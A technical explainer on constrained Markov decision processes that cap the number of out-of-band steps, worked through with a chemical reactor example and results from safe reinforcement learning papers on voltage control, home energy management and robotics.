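# Constraints that count out-of-range states in constrained Markov decision processes

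## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what is a target band?

A constrained Markov decision process models a controller that acts step by step under uncertainty. The controller tries to maximize its total reward while keeping a second total, the cost, under a limit on average, which the designer sets beforehand. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave the unified treatment that the field still cites. Researchers who want controllers to learn by trial and error without doing too much damage still start from it, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

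Many of the quantities that such a controller regulates should stay within a range, called the target band. For example, grid voltage has a minimum and a maximum, and a chemical reactor must be hot enough for the reaction to run but not too hot for the equipment. An out-of-band step is a time step at which the quantity lies outside the band. A simple way to include a band in the model is to assign a cost of 1 to each out-of-band step and 0 to every other step, so that the running total is the number of out-of-band steps so far.

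### The parts of the model

A controller might set the coolant flow of a chemical reactor at each time step. The state is the information it has about the process at that step, here the temperature and the concentration. The action is the flow it sets, for instance high or low. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which high coolant flow takes the reactor from medium to low temperature with probability 90%, and a disturbance keeps it at medium with probability 10%. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. What happened in the reactor an hour ago has no further influence on them unless the designer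 includes it in the state.

The reward is a number that the controller receives at each step, such as the amount of product made. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, whereas a randomised policy sets only the probability of each action, such as a 70% chance of high flow. Without constraints, some deterministic policy is always among the best, but constraints can make a randomised policy better than every deterministic one, as the reactor example below shows.

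An episode is one run of the process from start to finish, such as a batch or a shift. For processes with no natural end, one uses the long-run average per step instead. Discounting means that a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Discounting is mathematically convenient, but it gives late out-of-band steps less weight than early ones, even though they do the same harm. *A Unified Bellman Operator* discounts both reward and cost, while *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but adds up the cost without discounting.

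A designer who knows all the transition probabilities can compute a good policy. Reinforcement learning is used when nobody knows them well enough to do this. The controller, usually called the agent in this literature, tries actions, observes the results, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher total reward.

### A second running total

The constrained version keeps all of this and adds a cost c at each step, next to the reward r. For an episode of T steps the problem is then:

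maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] over all policies, subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here E is the average over the random ways an episode can unfold under the policy, and d is the limit. When the cost counts out-of-band steps, d is the budget, meaning the number or long-run rate of such steps that the designer will accept. A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. Altman had in mind a single controller that optimises one of several competing objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, while keeping the others within bounds.

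The limit applies to an average, so a policy can be feasible even if some of its episodes exceed the budget. Bloor and colleagues note that satisfying constraints in expectation is typically not enough for most engineering systems. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists grid voltage and vessel pressure among the limits that should hold at every step. A budget of out-of-band steps therefore suits a band that the process can occasionally leave with tolerable consequences, such as some spoiled product, but not one where a single excursion can burst a vessel.

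### The reactor example

A simple reactor example can be worked out by hand. The reactor is either in band or out of band, and its controller has two settings, slow and fast. When the reactor is in band, a step on the slow setting yields 1 unit of product, and the process then leaves the band with probability 0.02. A step on the fast setting yields 2 units, but the probability of leaving is 0.2. An out-of-band step yields nothing on either setting, and the process then returns to the band. The budget is 10 out-of-band steps per 100.

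The long-run rates follow from the average length of a cycle. On the slow setting, the process stays in band for an average of 1/0.02 = 50 steps and then spends one step outside, so 1 step in 51 is out of band, or 1.96 per 100. The 50 in-band steps yield 50 units over 51 steps, or 0.98 units per step. On the fast setting, the average stay is 1/0.2 = 5 steps, so 1 step in 6 is out of band, or 16.7 per 100. The average cycle yields 10 units over 6 steps, or 1.67 units per step.

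| Setting | Yield of an in-band step | Chance of leaving the band | Out-of-band steps per 100 | Units per step, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| Fast | 2 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 1.67 |

The slow setting uses about a fifth of the budget and loses a lot of potential product, while the fast setting exceeds the budget by 6.7 steps per 100. The controller does better if it picks the setting at random at each in-band step. If it chooses fast with probability q, the chance of leaving the band is p = 0.02 + 0.18q, and the share of out-of-band steps is p/(1 + p). This share is exactly 10% when p = 1/9, so q ≈ 0.51. The yield is then about 1.36 units per step, 38% more than on the slow setting, and no policy within the budget yields more.

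The need for randomness is a general feature of constrained problems. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, uses a two-state example to show that the loss from allowing only deterministic policies can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst. But little randomness is needed. For discounted totals, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The reactor has one constraint, and its best policy has one extra action.

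A plant might be reluctant to accept such a policy because, according to the blog post, randomisation raises questions of accountability and reproducibility. An operator who asked why the reactor was on the fast setting at a particular moment would learn that a random number generator had picked it. Strictly alternating between slow and fast at successive in-band steps gives nearly the same results (9.9 out-of-band steps per 100 and 1.35 units per step), but the controller must then remember the last setting it used as part of the state.

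### Why a limit rather than a fixed penalty?

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each out-of-band step may not keep the controller in the band, although it seems easier because it leaves an ordinary problem without constraints. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. With a constraint, the designer chooses the acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

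In the reactor example, no penalty singles out the policy that uses the full budget of 10 out-of-band steps per 100. With a penalty of w per out-of-band step, the slow setting is worth 0.98 − 0.0196w per step and the fast one 1.67 − 0.167w, so the two are equal at w ≈ 4.67. At a penalty of 4 the controller always runs fast and has 16.7 out-of-band steps per 100, while at 5 it always runs slow and has 1.96. At w ≈ 4.67 every mixture of the two settings is worth the same, including mixtures that exceed the budget.

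Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same failure in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place. Choosing between the two moves with equal probability solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that the agent will learn to meet the requirement.

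Even where a suitable penalty exists, it can be hard to find. The value 4.67 depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer of a learning controller does not know. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one cannot compute the right penalty from the desired level of safety before running the learning algorithm, and that too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour while too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters removed. Reaching that level by adjusting a penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one.

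Ramirez and colleagues add an argument about accountability, which seems at least as important for industrial plants. An inspector can check the records against a budget of 10 out-of-band steps per 100, and raising that budget to 15 visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty from 5 to 4 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

Penalties can still be the right choice. Ramirez and colleagues accept them for soft preferences and acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve. The choice depends largely on how much harm an out-of-band step does. Suppose each one spoils exactly 5 units of product and does no other harm. Then 5 is the correct penalty, the slow setting is the best policy, and a controller that uses its whole budget wastes product. The case for a limit is strongest where the requirement comes from outside, such as from a regulator or an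 equipment warranty, or where nobody can quantify the harm from an out-of-band step. Ray and colleagues base their case for limits on the premise that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which further reduction brings no meaningful gain. This is plausible for a tolerance in a product specification, but less so for wear on a vessel, where every out-of-band step may matter.

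### Safety after learning and safety during learning

The constraint in the definition applies to a single policy, but a controller goes through many policies as it learns. If it learns on the real plant, the plant runs under each of them. Suppose the reactor's controller spends its first 10,000 steps on the fast setting before it settles on the best mixture. About 1,667 of those steps are out of band, while the budget would allow 1,000. The final policy meets the budget from then on, but the plant has already spent about 667 too many steps out of band.

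Violating constraints during training hardly matters in a simulator. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) stress that real systems often have no separate training environment, so exploratory actions have real consequences. They distinguish methods that aim for safety during training, some of which have learned a task without any violations, from methods that violate the constraints during training but produce a policy that satisfies them. They recommend tracking the number of violations of each constraint both during and after training.

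Ray and colleagues likewise measure the final policy and the training run separately. They compare the final policy's average cost per episode with the limit, and they measure training by the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. In their 18 simulated robot tasks, where each unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, they tested a standard learning algorithm with and without a penalty that adapts during training. With the adaptive penalty, the final policies exceeded the limit by only 2.6% as much as those trained without it, but the cost rate was still 24.5% of the other version's. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the cost rate also includes costs that the limit permits. Still, the first figure alone would give a much too favourable idea of what happened during training. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate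 is also incomplete, because a run with violent swings in cost can have the same average as a steady one.

They also state that the constrained model does not, by itself, describe how to stay within the limit while exploring. The budget determines which finished policies are acceptable. Protecting the plant during learning requires an additional safeguard, either in the learning algorithm or in a separate component that checks the algorithm's actions.

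## How is a cap on out-of-band steps written as a constraint?

The designer of a counting constraint has to choose several details of the cost and the budget, and some of these choices change which controllers satisfy the constraint.

### The cost of one time step

The Heaviside step function H(z) is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. For a quantity x with lower limit l and upper limit u, the cost of a time step is

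c(x) = H(x − u) + H(l − x)

The first term is 1 when the quantity is too high, and the second is 1 when it is too low. Suppose the reactor's target band runs from 150 to 160 °C. At 163 °C the cost is H(3) + H(−13) = 1 + 0 = 1, and at 155 °C it is H(−5) + H(−5) = 0. The temperature cannot be above 160 °C and below 150 °C at once, so the sum never reaches 2. It therefore equals the indicator of "x is outside the band", a function that is 1 when that condition holds and 0 otherwise. Most papers write the indicator instead of the sum. A one-sided limit needs only one term, as in the process-control example of Bloor and colleagues, which has a maximum temperature but no minimum.

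A reading exactly at a limit, such as 160 °C, is in band if H(0) = 0 and out of band if H(0) = 1. Wang, Yu and colleagues, in *Safe Off-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control*, use strict inequalities to define voltage violations in a power network, so a voltage at the limit is in band. The choice rarely matters for a finely measured quantity, but it can matter if the sensor rounds to whole degrees, because a controller that saves energy or raises output often holds the quantity at the edge of the band.

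The constraint must also specify which state determines the cost of each step. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced a widely used learning algorithm, defines the cost as a function of the present state, the action and the next state, so an action's cost can depend on the state it leads to. If the cost depends only on the present state, the total also includes the starting state, which no action can change, so starting out of band counts toward the cap under every policy.

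### Several quantities at once

A power network has a voltage at every node, so the designer must decide how to combine the nodes' costs. Wang and colleagues add them up, so a step with 30 nodes out of band has a cost of 30. Qu, Ma and Wu, in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, start from a cost of 1 whenever any node is out of band. Suppose one node is out of band for 30 steps on Monday, and 30 nodes are out of band for one step on Tuesday. The sum over nodes is 30 on both days, while the any-node cost is 30 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. Both costs allow all the out-of-band steps within the budget to fall on the customers of one node.

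Separate constraints, each with its own budget, prevent this. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, separates costs by type. One task, with twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads, records voltage, thermal and device violations as three costs.

Adding constraints need not require much more data. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning with Safety Constraints* that the number of samples sufficient to learn a near-optimal policy grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. With 100 states, 10 actions, 100-step episodes and a 5% failure tolerance, going from 1 to 100 constraints raises their bound by about 20%.

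Fixed penalties become much harder to set as the number of requirements grows. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time. Of 49 combinations of two penalties, only two gave a policy that met both requirements and still did the task well. When they added a third requirement, none of 343 combinations did.

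### Sum, discounted sum or long-run rate

The budget can apply to the plain sum of the costs over an episode, to a discounted sum or to a long-run rate. For the reactor, with its budget of 10 out-of-band steps per 100 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the three versions are:

| Version | Constraint | Reactor's budget d | Weight of a step at time 500, relative to time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_(T−1)] ≤ d | 100 | 1 |
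| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d | 10 | 0.0066 |
| Long-run rate | limit of E[c₀ + … + c_(T−1)]/T as T grows ≤ d | 0.1 | 1 |

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected sum for any undesirable region of states, S_H:

E[Σ 1{x_t ∈ S_H} | x₀, π] ≤ d₀, with the sum running from t = 0 to T* − 1

Here 1{…} is the indicator, x₀ is the starting state, π is the policy, and T* is the time at which the episode ends. Chow and colleagues give the example of system maintenance, where a system can tolerate only a fixed expected number of visits to a hazardous region. If S_H contains every state in which the quantity is outside the target band, the constraint limits the expected number of out-of-band steps. Chow and colleagues also show that, under this constraint, the probability of ever entering the region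 is at most d₀.

The end time T* can depend on the policy, so an agent may be able to meet the budget by finishing early. A reactor that completes its batch in 100 steps instead of 1,000 could be out of band for all 100 and still meet a budget of 100. A budget on the fraction of steps out of band avoids this if the designer divides by the actual length of the episode.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes the discounted version of the same constraint as one of seven common formulations. Discounting gives later steps less weight, which can severely distort a count. At γ = 0.99, an out-of-band step at time 500 has about 1/150 of the weight of one at time 0. All steps from time 500 onwards have a combined weight of about 0.66, while the step at time 0 has a weight of 1. A process that left the band at time 500 and never returned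 would therefore use less of its budget than one with a single out-of-band step at the start.

In the reactor example, a controller could run on the slow setting for about 60 steps and on the fast setting from then on. This meets the discounted budget of 10, but over 1,000 steps it leads to about 158 out-of-band steps, well over the 100 that the plain sum allows. If the same discount applies to the reward, the controller gains nothing from this order, because the extra product also comes late, but the constraint still allows it. If the reward is undiscounted, the controller earns about 1,625 units, compared with 1,360 for the best policy under the plain sum.

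A larger γ reduces the distortion. At γ = 0.999, a step at time 500 has a weight of 0.61. *ECO* (2026), a paper on walking robots, recommends discounted sums for long-term requirements such as energy use over a period. For out-of-band steps, a discounted sum is sound only if the period is short compared with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

When the budget is zero, the discount doesn't affect which policies are feasible, because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. For example, Wang and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and episodes of 168 hours. They convert a per-step limit into a discounted budget by multiplying it by (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is about 82 here, but their limit is zero, so the discounted budget is also zero.

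Roy and colleagues use the same kind of conversion in reverse. If the cost is an indicator, dividing the discounted budget by the sum of the discount weights gives a number between 0 and 1, which the designer can read as the share of time the behaviour may take up. "Avoid forbidden terrain 99% of the time" becomes a limit of 0.01, and the designer needs no trial runs to find a realistic range of costs. This share still gives early steps more weight, so in practice Roy and colleagues weight all the steps in a batch of experience equally when they average the cost. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, define the constraint with a discount but judge the final policies by the undiscounted cost per episode. To know what a published budget permits, a reader has to check whether it refers to the discounted or the undiscounted cost.

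The long-run rate has the opposite weakness. A reactor that spends its first 1,000 steps out of band and then stays in band forever has a long-run rate of zero. The rate suits a plant that runs for years after a short start-up, but is of little use for a batch process.

### Counting steps and counting exits

Some harm occurs when the quantity leaves the band, and not for as long as it stays outside. Leaving may trip a protective relay or oblige an operator to respond to an alarm. The appropriate cost is then 1 for each exit:

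e_t = (1 − c(x_(t−1))) · c(x_t)

This equals 1 only if the previous step was in band and the current step is out of band. A stretch of 30 out-of-band steps counts as one exit, while 30 separate one-step excursions count as 30. In the reactor example, the process always returns after one step, so the number of exits equals the number of out-of-band steps. If each excursion lasted five steps, 10 out-of-band steps would make only two exits.

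Counting exits from the band requires knowing the previous state. A cost defined on transitions, as in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, can depend on both states. If the cost may depend only on the present state, the designer must add a bit to the state to record whether the previous step was in band. Chow and colleagues use a similar bit to impose a cost only on the first entry into a hazardous region. Their bit never resets, but a bit for counting exits must reset when the quantity returns to the band.

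A cap on exits needs to be paired with a cap on out-of-band steps. Under a cap on exits alone, an agent can let the quantity leave the band once and never bring it back, because staying outside adds nothing to the exit count and returning creates the risk of another exit.

### Count and depth

The step function ignores depth, meaning how far outside the band the quantity is. Depth has a formula of its own:

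D(x) = max(0, x − u) + max(0, l − x)

At 163 °C the reactor's depth is 3 degrees, and anywhere in the band it is zero. The following two excursions have the same summed depth but very different counts:

| Excursion | Out-of-band steps | Exits | Summed depth | Summed squared depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 3 degrees out | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Thirty steps in a row, 0.1 degrees out | 30 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |

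Counting out-of-band steps suits harm that depends on time spent outside the band and hardly at all on distance from it. Examples are a product specification that makes anything produced outside the band scrap, and a supply contract that promises a voltage within limits for a certain share of hours. Summing the distance outside the band over all steps suits harm that grows roughly in proportion to the deviation, such as discomfort in a cold room. Summing the squared distance is better where large deviations do disproportionate damage, as with mechanical stress. None of these totals is adequate for a vessel that bursts at a certain pressure, since only the highest pressure matters.

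Designers also mix counts of violations with measures of their size. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of planning problems from operations research, charges a fixed amount for exceeding the permitted number of generators in a region, plus an amount that grows with the square of the excess, so even a tiny excess has a noticeable cost. In *CRAX*, exceeding a speed limit costs 1 per step, while rising above a height limit has a cost that grows with the excess. Tomilin and colleagues apply a threshold of 25 to both tasks. This allows 25 steps over the limit per episode in the speed task, but in the height task it limits the accumulated excess, which doesn't translate directly into time.

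### What published controllers measure

Most voltage controllers use a count as the constraint cost, but what is counted varies. Wang and colleagues count the nodes out of band each hour, so their weekly total is in node-hours. On a 34-node network, a standard learning algorithm with a fixed penalty averaged 630 node-hours per week, which can exceed the 168 hours in a week because several nodes can be out of band at once. Constrained Policy Optimization averaged 27, and their own method averaged 0.06. They add that the average depth of the remaining excursions was much less than 1% of the nominal voltage, which the count does not measure.

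Qu and colleagues tested three costs with the same learning method on simulated networks of 33, 141 and 322 nodes. The band was 95% to 105% of the nominal voltage. The costs were the any-node cost, a three-level cost (0 if all nodes are in band, 0.5 if at least 90% are, and 1 otherwise), and the average deviation from the nominal voltage. With the any-node cost, the agents learned to keep every node in band on the smallest network but failed on the two larger ones. Qu and colleagues suggest that this cost gave the agents too little information on the larger networks, because it is the same whether one node is out of band or a hundred. The three-level cost did best overall.

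The average deviation did poorly on the network with 141 nodes, and they suggest this is because it blurs the boundary of the band. A calculation for the largest network supports this. If every node is at 96% of the nominal voltage, all are in band and the average deviation is 4%. If one node is at 94% and the rest are at the nominal voltage, one node is out of band, but the average deviation is only about 0.02%. Minimising the average deviation therefore strongly favours the second situation. Depth does not have this defect because it is measured from the edge of the band.

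A controller can also use the two measures for different purposes. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026), the controller simulates the effect of each proposed action before carrying it out. It uses an any-node indicator to decide whether to correct the action, and the signed depth at the affected node to help set the size of the correction.

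In *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) add up how far the temperature is outside a target band instead of counting the hours outside it. Their controller runs the heat pump, home battery and car charger of a simulated house in Wellington. The band is 20 to 24 °C when people are at home and 16 to 28 °C otherwise. Each hour's cost is the number of degrees outside the band, and the limit is 2 degree-hours per day. This allows one hour at 2 degrees outside the band or 20 hours at 0.1 degrees outside it. They discount the reward at 0.99 but leave the cost undiscounted so that it matches the total they want to limit.

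They report the hours outside the band as well, and the two measures rank some controllers in opposite order:

| Controller | Hours out of band per year | Summed depth, degree-hours per day | Average depth when outside, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 103 | 0.137 | 0.5 |
| Fixed rules | 329 | 0.394 | 0.4 |
| Learned with fixed penalties and a one-step correction | 726 | 1.332 | 0.7 |
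| Planning from forecasts | 1,443 | 0.605 | 0.15 |

The planning controller was outside the band for twice as many hours as the learned controller with fixed penalties, but its summed depth was less than half as large. Yuan and colleagues require that at most 10% of weeks exceed the weekly comfort budget. The planner passes because it exceeded the budget in only 3.8% of weeks, while the learned controller fails at 29.6%. If the constraint instead capped out-of-band hours at 10% of the year, or 878 hours, the learned controller would pass and the planner would fail.

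### What each measure rewards

A reward-maximising agent will let the quantity go further outside the band if that increases its reward, because an out-of-band step adds the same amount to the count at any distance. Suppose the reactor gets a third setting, "surge". An in-band step on surge yields 3 units, and the chance of leaving the band is 0.2, the same as on the fast setting. But excursions from surge go 3 degrees outside the band, while those from the slow and fast settings go only 0.1 degrees outside.

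A cap on the count treats surge and fast the same, so the agent replaces fast with surge in its mixture. Its yield rises from 1.36 to 1.81 units per step, and it still meets its budget exactly, with 10 out-of-band steps per 100. But the excursions are deeper, and their summed depth rises from 1 degree to about 27 degrees per 100 steps.

Capping summed depth at 1 degree per 100 steps would make surge unattractive, because one surge excursion uses as much of the budget as 30 excursions from the fast setting. The best policy is again the mixture of slow and fast. But if the designer relaxes the cap to 2 degrees per 100 steps, the agent can run on the fast setting almost all the time, which puts the process out of band for 16.7 steps per 100, most of them by only a tenth of a degree. That is the wrong behaviour to reward if each of those steps spoils product.

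A designer who wants to prevent both can use two counting constraints with different bands, such as at most 10 steps per 100 outside the target band and at most 1 step per 1,000 more than 2 degrees outside it. The agent could then use surge very rarely.

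## Does a cap on the average protect each episode?

Policies with the same average count can have very different counts in individual episodes. Suppose the budget is an expected count of 1. One policy has exactly one out-of-band step in every episode. Another has none in 99 episodes out of 100, and 100 in the remaining one. Both have an expected count of 1, so both are feasible.

Which policy is safer depends on how many out-of-band steps it takes to cause harm. If one does no damage but 20 ruin a batch, the regular policy ruins no batches and the clustered policy ruins 1% of them. If a single out-of-band step shuts down the plant, the regular policy causes a shutdown in every episode and the clustered policy in only 1% of them.

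The reactor has a milder form of the problem. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 100 out-of-band steps, the best mixture of slow and fast averages almost exactly 100 per episode, but about 47% of its episodes exceed the budget.

Agents can also meet a cap on the average by acting more safely in some episodes than in others. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum under a cap on an expected safety cost. Agents trained with two standard constrained algorithms met the cap by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Some of their episodes resembled those of an agent trained without any constraint, even though the pendulum moved deterministically.

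### What the average implies about a single episode

Two inequalities connect the expected count to probabilities. Let N be the number of out-of-band steps in an episode. Boole's inequality explains the bound from Chow and colleagues on the chance of ever leaving the band:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. Here the events are "step 0 is out of band", "step 1 is out of band" and so on. Each step's expected cost equals the chance that it is out of band, so these chances sum to the expected count.

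Wachi and colleagues call the cap on the count a conservative approximation of a cap on the probability. Every policy with an expected count of at most 0.05 leaves the band in at most 5% of episodes, but some policies that leave it that rarely have a much higher expected count. The difference between the expected count and the probability of leaving is the expected number of out-of-band steps after the first one in each episode. This difference is zero for the regular policy and large for the clustered policy, which has a 1% chance of leaving but a bound of 100%.

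On the reactor's slow setting, the expected count over 10 decisions is 0.196, which is a close upper bound on the 18.3% chance of leaving the band. Over 100 decisions, the chance is 87%, but the expected count is 1.96, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

Markov's inequality covers larger counts. For any k above zero, and a policy that meets the budget d:

P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N]/k ≤ d/k

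If we replace N, the number of out-of-band steps in an episode, with k when N ≥ k and with 0 otherwise, the count never increases, so the new average, k · P(N ≥ k), is at most E[N]. Dividing by k gives the bound P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N]/k. A designer who wants at most 1% of episodes to have 20 or more out-of-band steps can therefore set the budget to 0.2.

Markov's inequality is exact when every episode has either no out-of-band steps or exactly k, as under the clustered policy with k = 100. It is loose when the count varies little between episodes. For the reactor's best mixture, it gives an upper bound of one half on the probability that a 1,000-step episode has 200 or more out-of-band steps. The actual probability is far below one in a billion, because the count has a standard deviation of only about 8.5.

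### Using a count to limit a probability

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) starts from the requirement that the process stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This is much stricter than requiring probability 1 − δ at each time separately. On the slow setting, the reactor is in band with probability at least 98% at every step, but it stays in band throughout 100 decisions in only 13% of episodes.

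When nobody knows the transition probabilities, there is no straightforward way to adjust a policy to meet the whole-episode requirement. Paternain and colleagues replace it with a requirement on the average probability of being in the safe set. For steps numbered 0 to T, this is:

[P(step 0 in band) + … + P(step T in band)]/(T + 1) ≥ 1 − δ + ε

The left side is an expected total, so ordinary learning algorithms can handle it. With ε = 0, the requirement is too weak, because a policy could leave the band briefly in every episode and still meet it. Paternain and colleagues prove that ε = δT/(T + 1) restores the original guarantee. The right side is then 1 − δ/(T + 1), so the expected number of out-of-band states in an episode is at most δ. By Boole's inequality, the probability of leaving the band at least once is also at most δ.

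Protecting each episode this way requires a very small budget. To guarantee a 95% chance of staying in band over 100 steps, the expected count must be at most 0.05, or an average of one out-of-band step in 20 episodes. Paternain and colleagues show that a policy that meets this limit exists if some policy leaves the band in at most 0.05% of episodes. Even if that policy spent those episodes entirely out of band, its expected count would be 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05.

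With discounting, the guarantee holds only up to a time T₀ that the designer chooses, and the discounted budget must be δγ^T₀. The factor γ^T₀ is necessary because an out-of-band step at time T₀ adds only γ^T₀ to the discounted sum. For δ = 5%, γ = 0.99 and T₀ = 500, the budget is about 0.00033.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the reward that this substitution can cost. Let R_prob be the highest expected reward under the cap on the probability, and R_count the highest under the stricter cap on the count. Then:

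R_count ≤ R_prob ≤ R_count + λδT/(T + 1)

Here λ is the optimal multiplier of the count problem, the rate at which the best reward rises as the designer relaxes the required share of in-band time. The left inequality holds because every policy that meets the count cap also meets the probability cap. The right inequality holds because a policy that leaves the band in at most a share δ of episodes is in band for at least a share 1 − δ of the time. R_prob is therefore no higher than the best reward under this looser requirement. The required share is δT/(T + 1) lower than in the count problem, which raises the best reward by at most λδT/(T + 1). The argument assumes that the agent can represent any policy.

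The bound shrinks as δ approaches zero, but Chen and colleagues warn that λ depends on δ. λ can also be large: if allowing one more out-of-band step is worth 5 units of product, then for 100-step episodes λ is 500, and at δ = 5% the loss could reach about 25 units per episode. The loss is most likely to matter when excursions are long. If each excursion lasts ten steps, a cap of 0.05 on the expected count allows one in only 0.5% of episodes, a tenth of what the probability cap allows.

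Chen and colleagues therefore derive a gradient for the probability itself, so that an agent can learn from it directly. But a cap on the probability of ever leaving the band gives the agent no reason to return once the process has left, because the episode has already failed. A plant that is harmed by long excursions also needs a cap on the number of out-of-range states.

### Stricter caps

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sorts caps by whether they apply on average, with high probability or with certainty, and by whether they apply at the end of an episode or at every moment. For the reactor with 100 decisions and a budget of 10, the main forms are:

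| Cap | Condition | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| On average | E[N] ≤ d | Feasible: the slow setting averages 1.96 |
| With high probability | P(N > d) ≤ δ | Feasible for δ = 0.001%: the slow setting exceeds 10 in about 2 episodes per million |
| In every episode | P(N ≤ d) = 1 | Infeasible |
| At every moment | P(count so far ≤ d at all times) = 1 | Infeasible |

For a count, the last two conditions are equivalent, because the count never falls during an episode. They differ when costs can be negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car that can refuel on the way but must never run out of fuel between stations. The paper also extends its method to budgets that vary with time, which would let a designer release the reactor's allowance gradually so that the controller cannot use all of it in the first few minutes.

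The strictest cap allows no out-of-band steps. The reactor cannot meet it, because even on the slow setting the chance of staying in band for 100 decisions is only 0.98^100, or about 13%. A cap of 10 also fails, because on either setting the process could leave the band at every opportunity, alternating between in band and out of band for a total of 50 out-of-band steps. This is extremely unlikely on the slow setting, but the cap must hold with probability 1. Every cap below 50 is therefore infeasible, and a cap of 50 or more has no effect.

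*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) explains why some strict budgets are much easier to keep than others. If an action uses a known amount of a resource, the controller can rule out any action that would exceed the budget, provided that doing nothing uses none of the resource. But an unsafe temperature depends on future random transitions, so this method cannot prevent it. A cap that holds in every episode suits a process whose disturbances have a known maximum size and whose controller can always counter them. If large disturbances are rare but possible, a high-probability cap is more sensible. Wachi and colleagues add that requiring a cap to hold with probability 1 usually reduces the reward.

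### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The stricter caps require a controller that tracks how much of its budget it has used. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, prove this with a small example. An agent can go left, which earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. With a damage budget of d, the best policy goes left d times and then right. A policy without memory that goes left with positive probability may do so more than d times, so its only safe choice is always to go right.

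The remedy is to add the remaining budget b to the state:

1. At the start of the episode, b₀ = d.
2. After each step, the controller subtracts the cost: b_(t+1) = b_t − c_t.
3. The policy chooses its next action from both the process state and b.
4. The training reward or the set of permitted actions changes so that b stays at or above zero.

The new state is still Markov, because the next value of b depends only on its current value and the current cost. Wachi and colleagues show that the cap on the total then becomes a requirement that the cost of each step not exceed the remaining budget b. When the cost is a count, any step is acceptable while b is at least 1, but only in-band steps are acceptable when b = 0.

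With discounting, the update is b_(t+1) = (b_t − c_t)/γ. Dividing by γ accounts for the lower weight of later costs, and it makes an unused budget grow. At γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 grows to about 27 after 100 steps with no cost.

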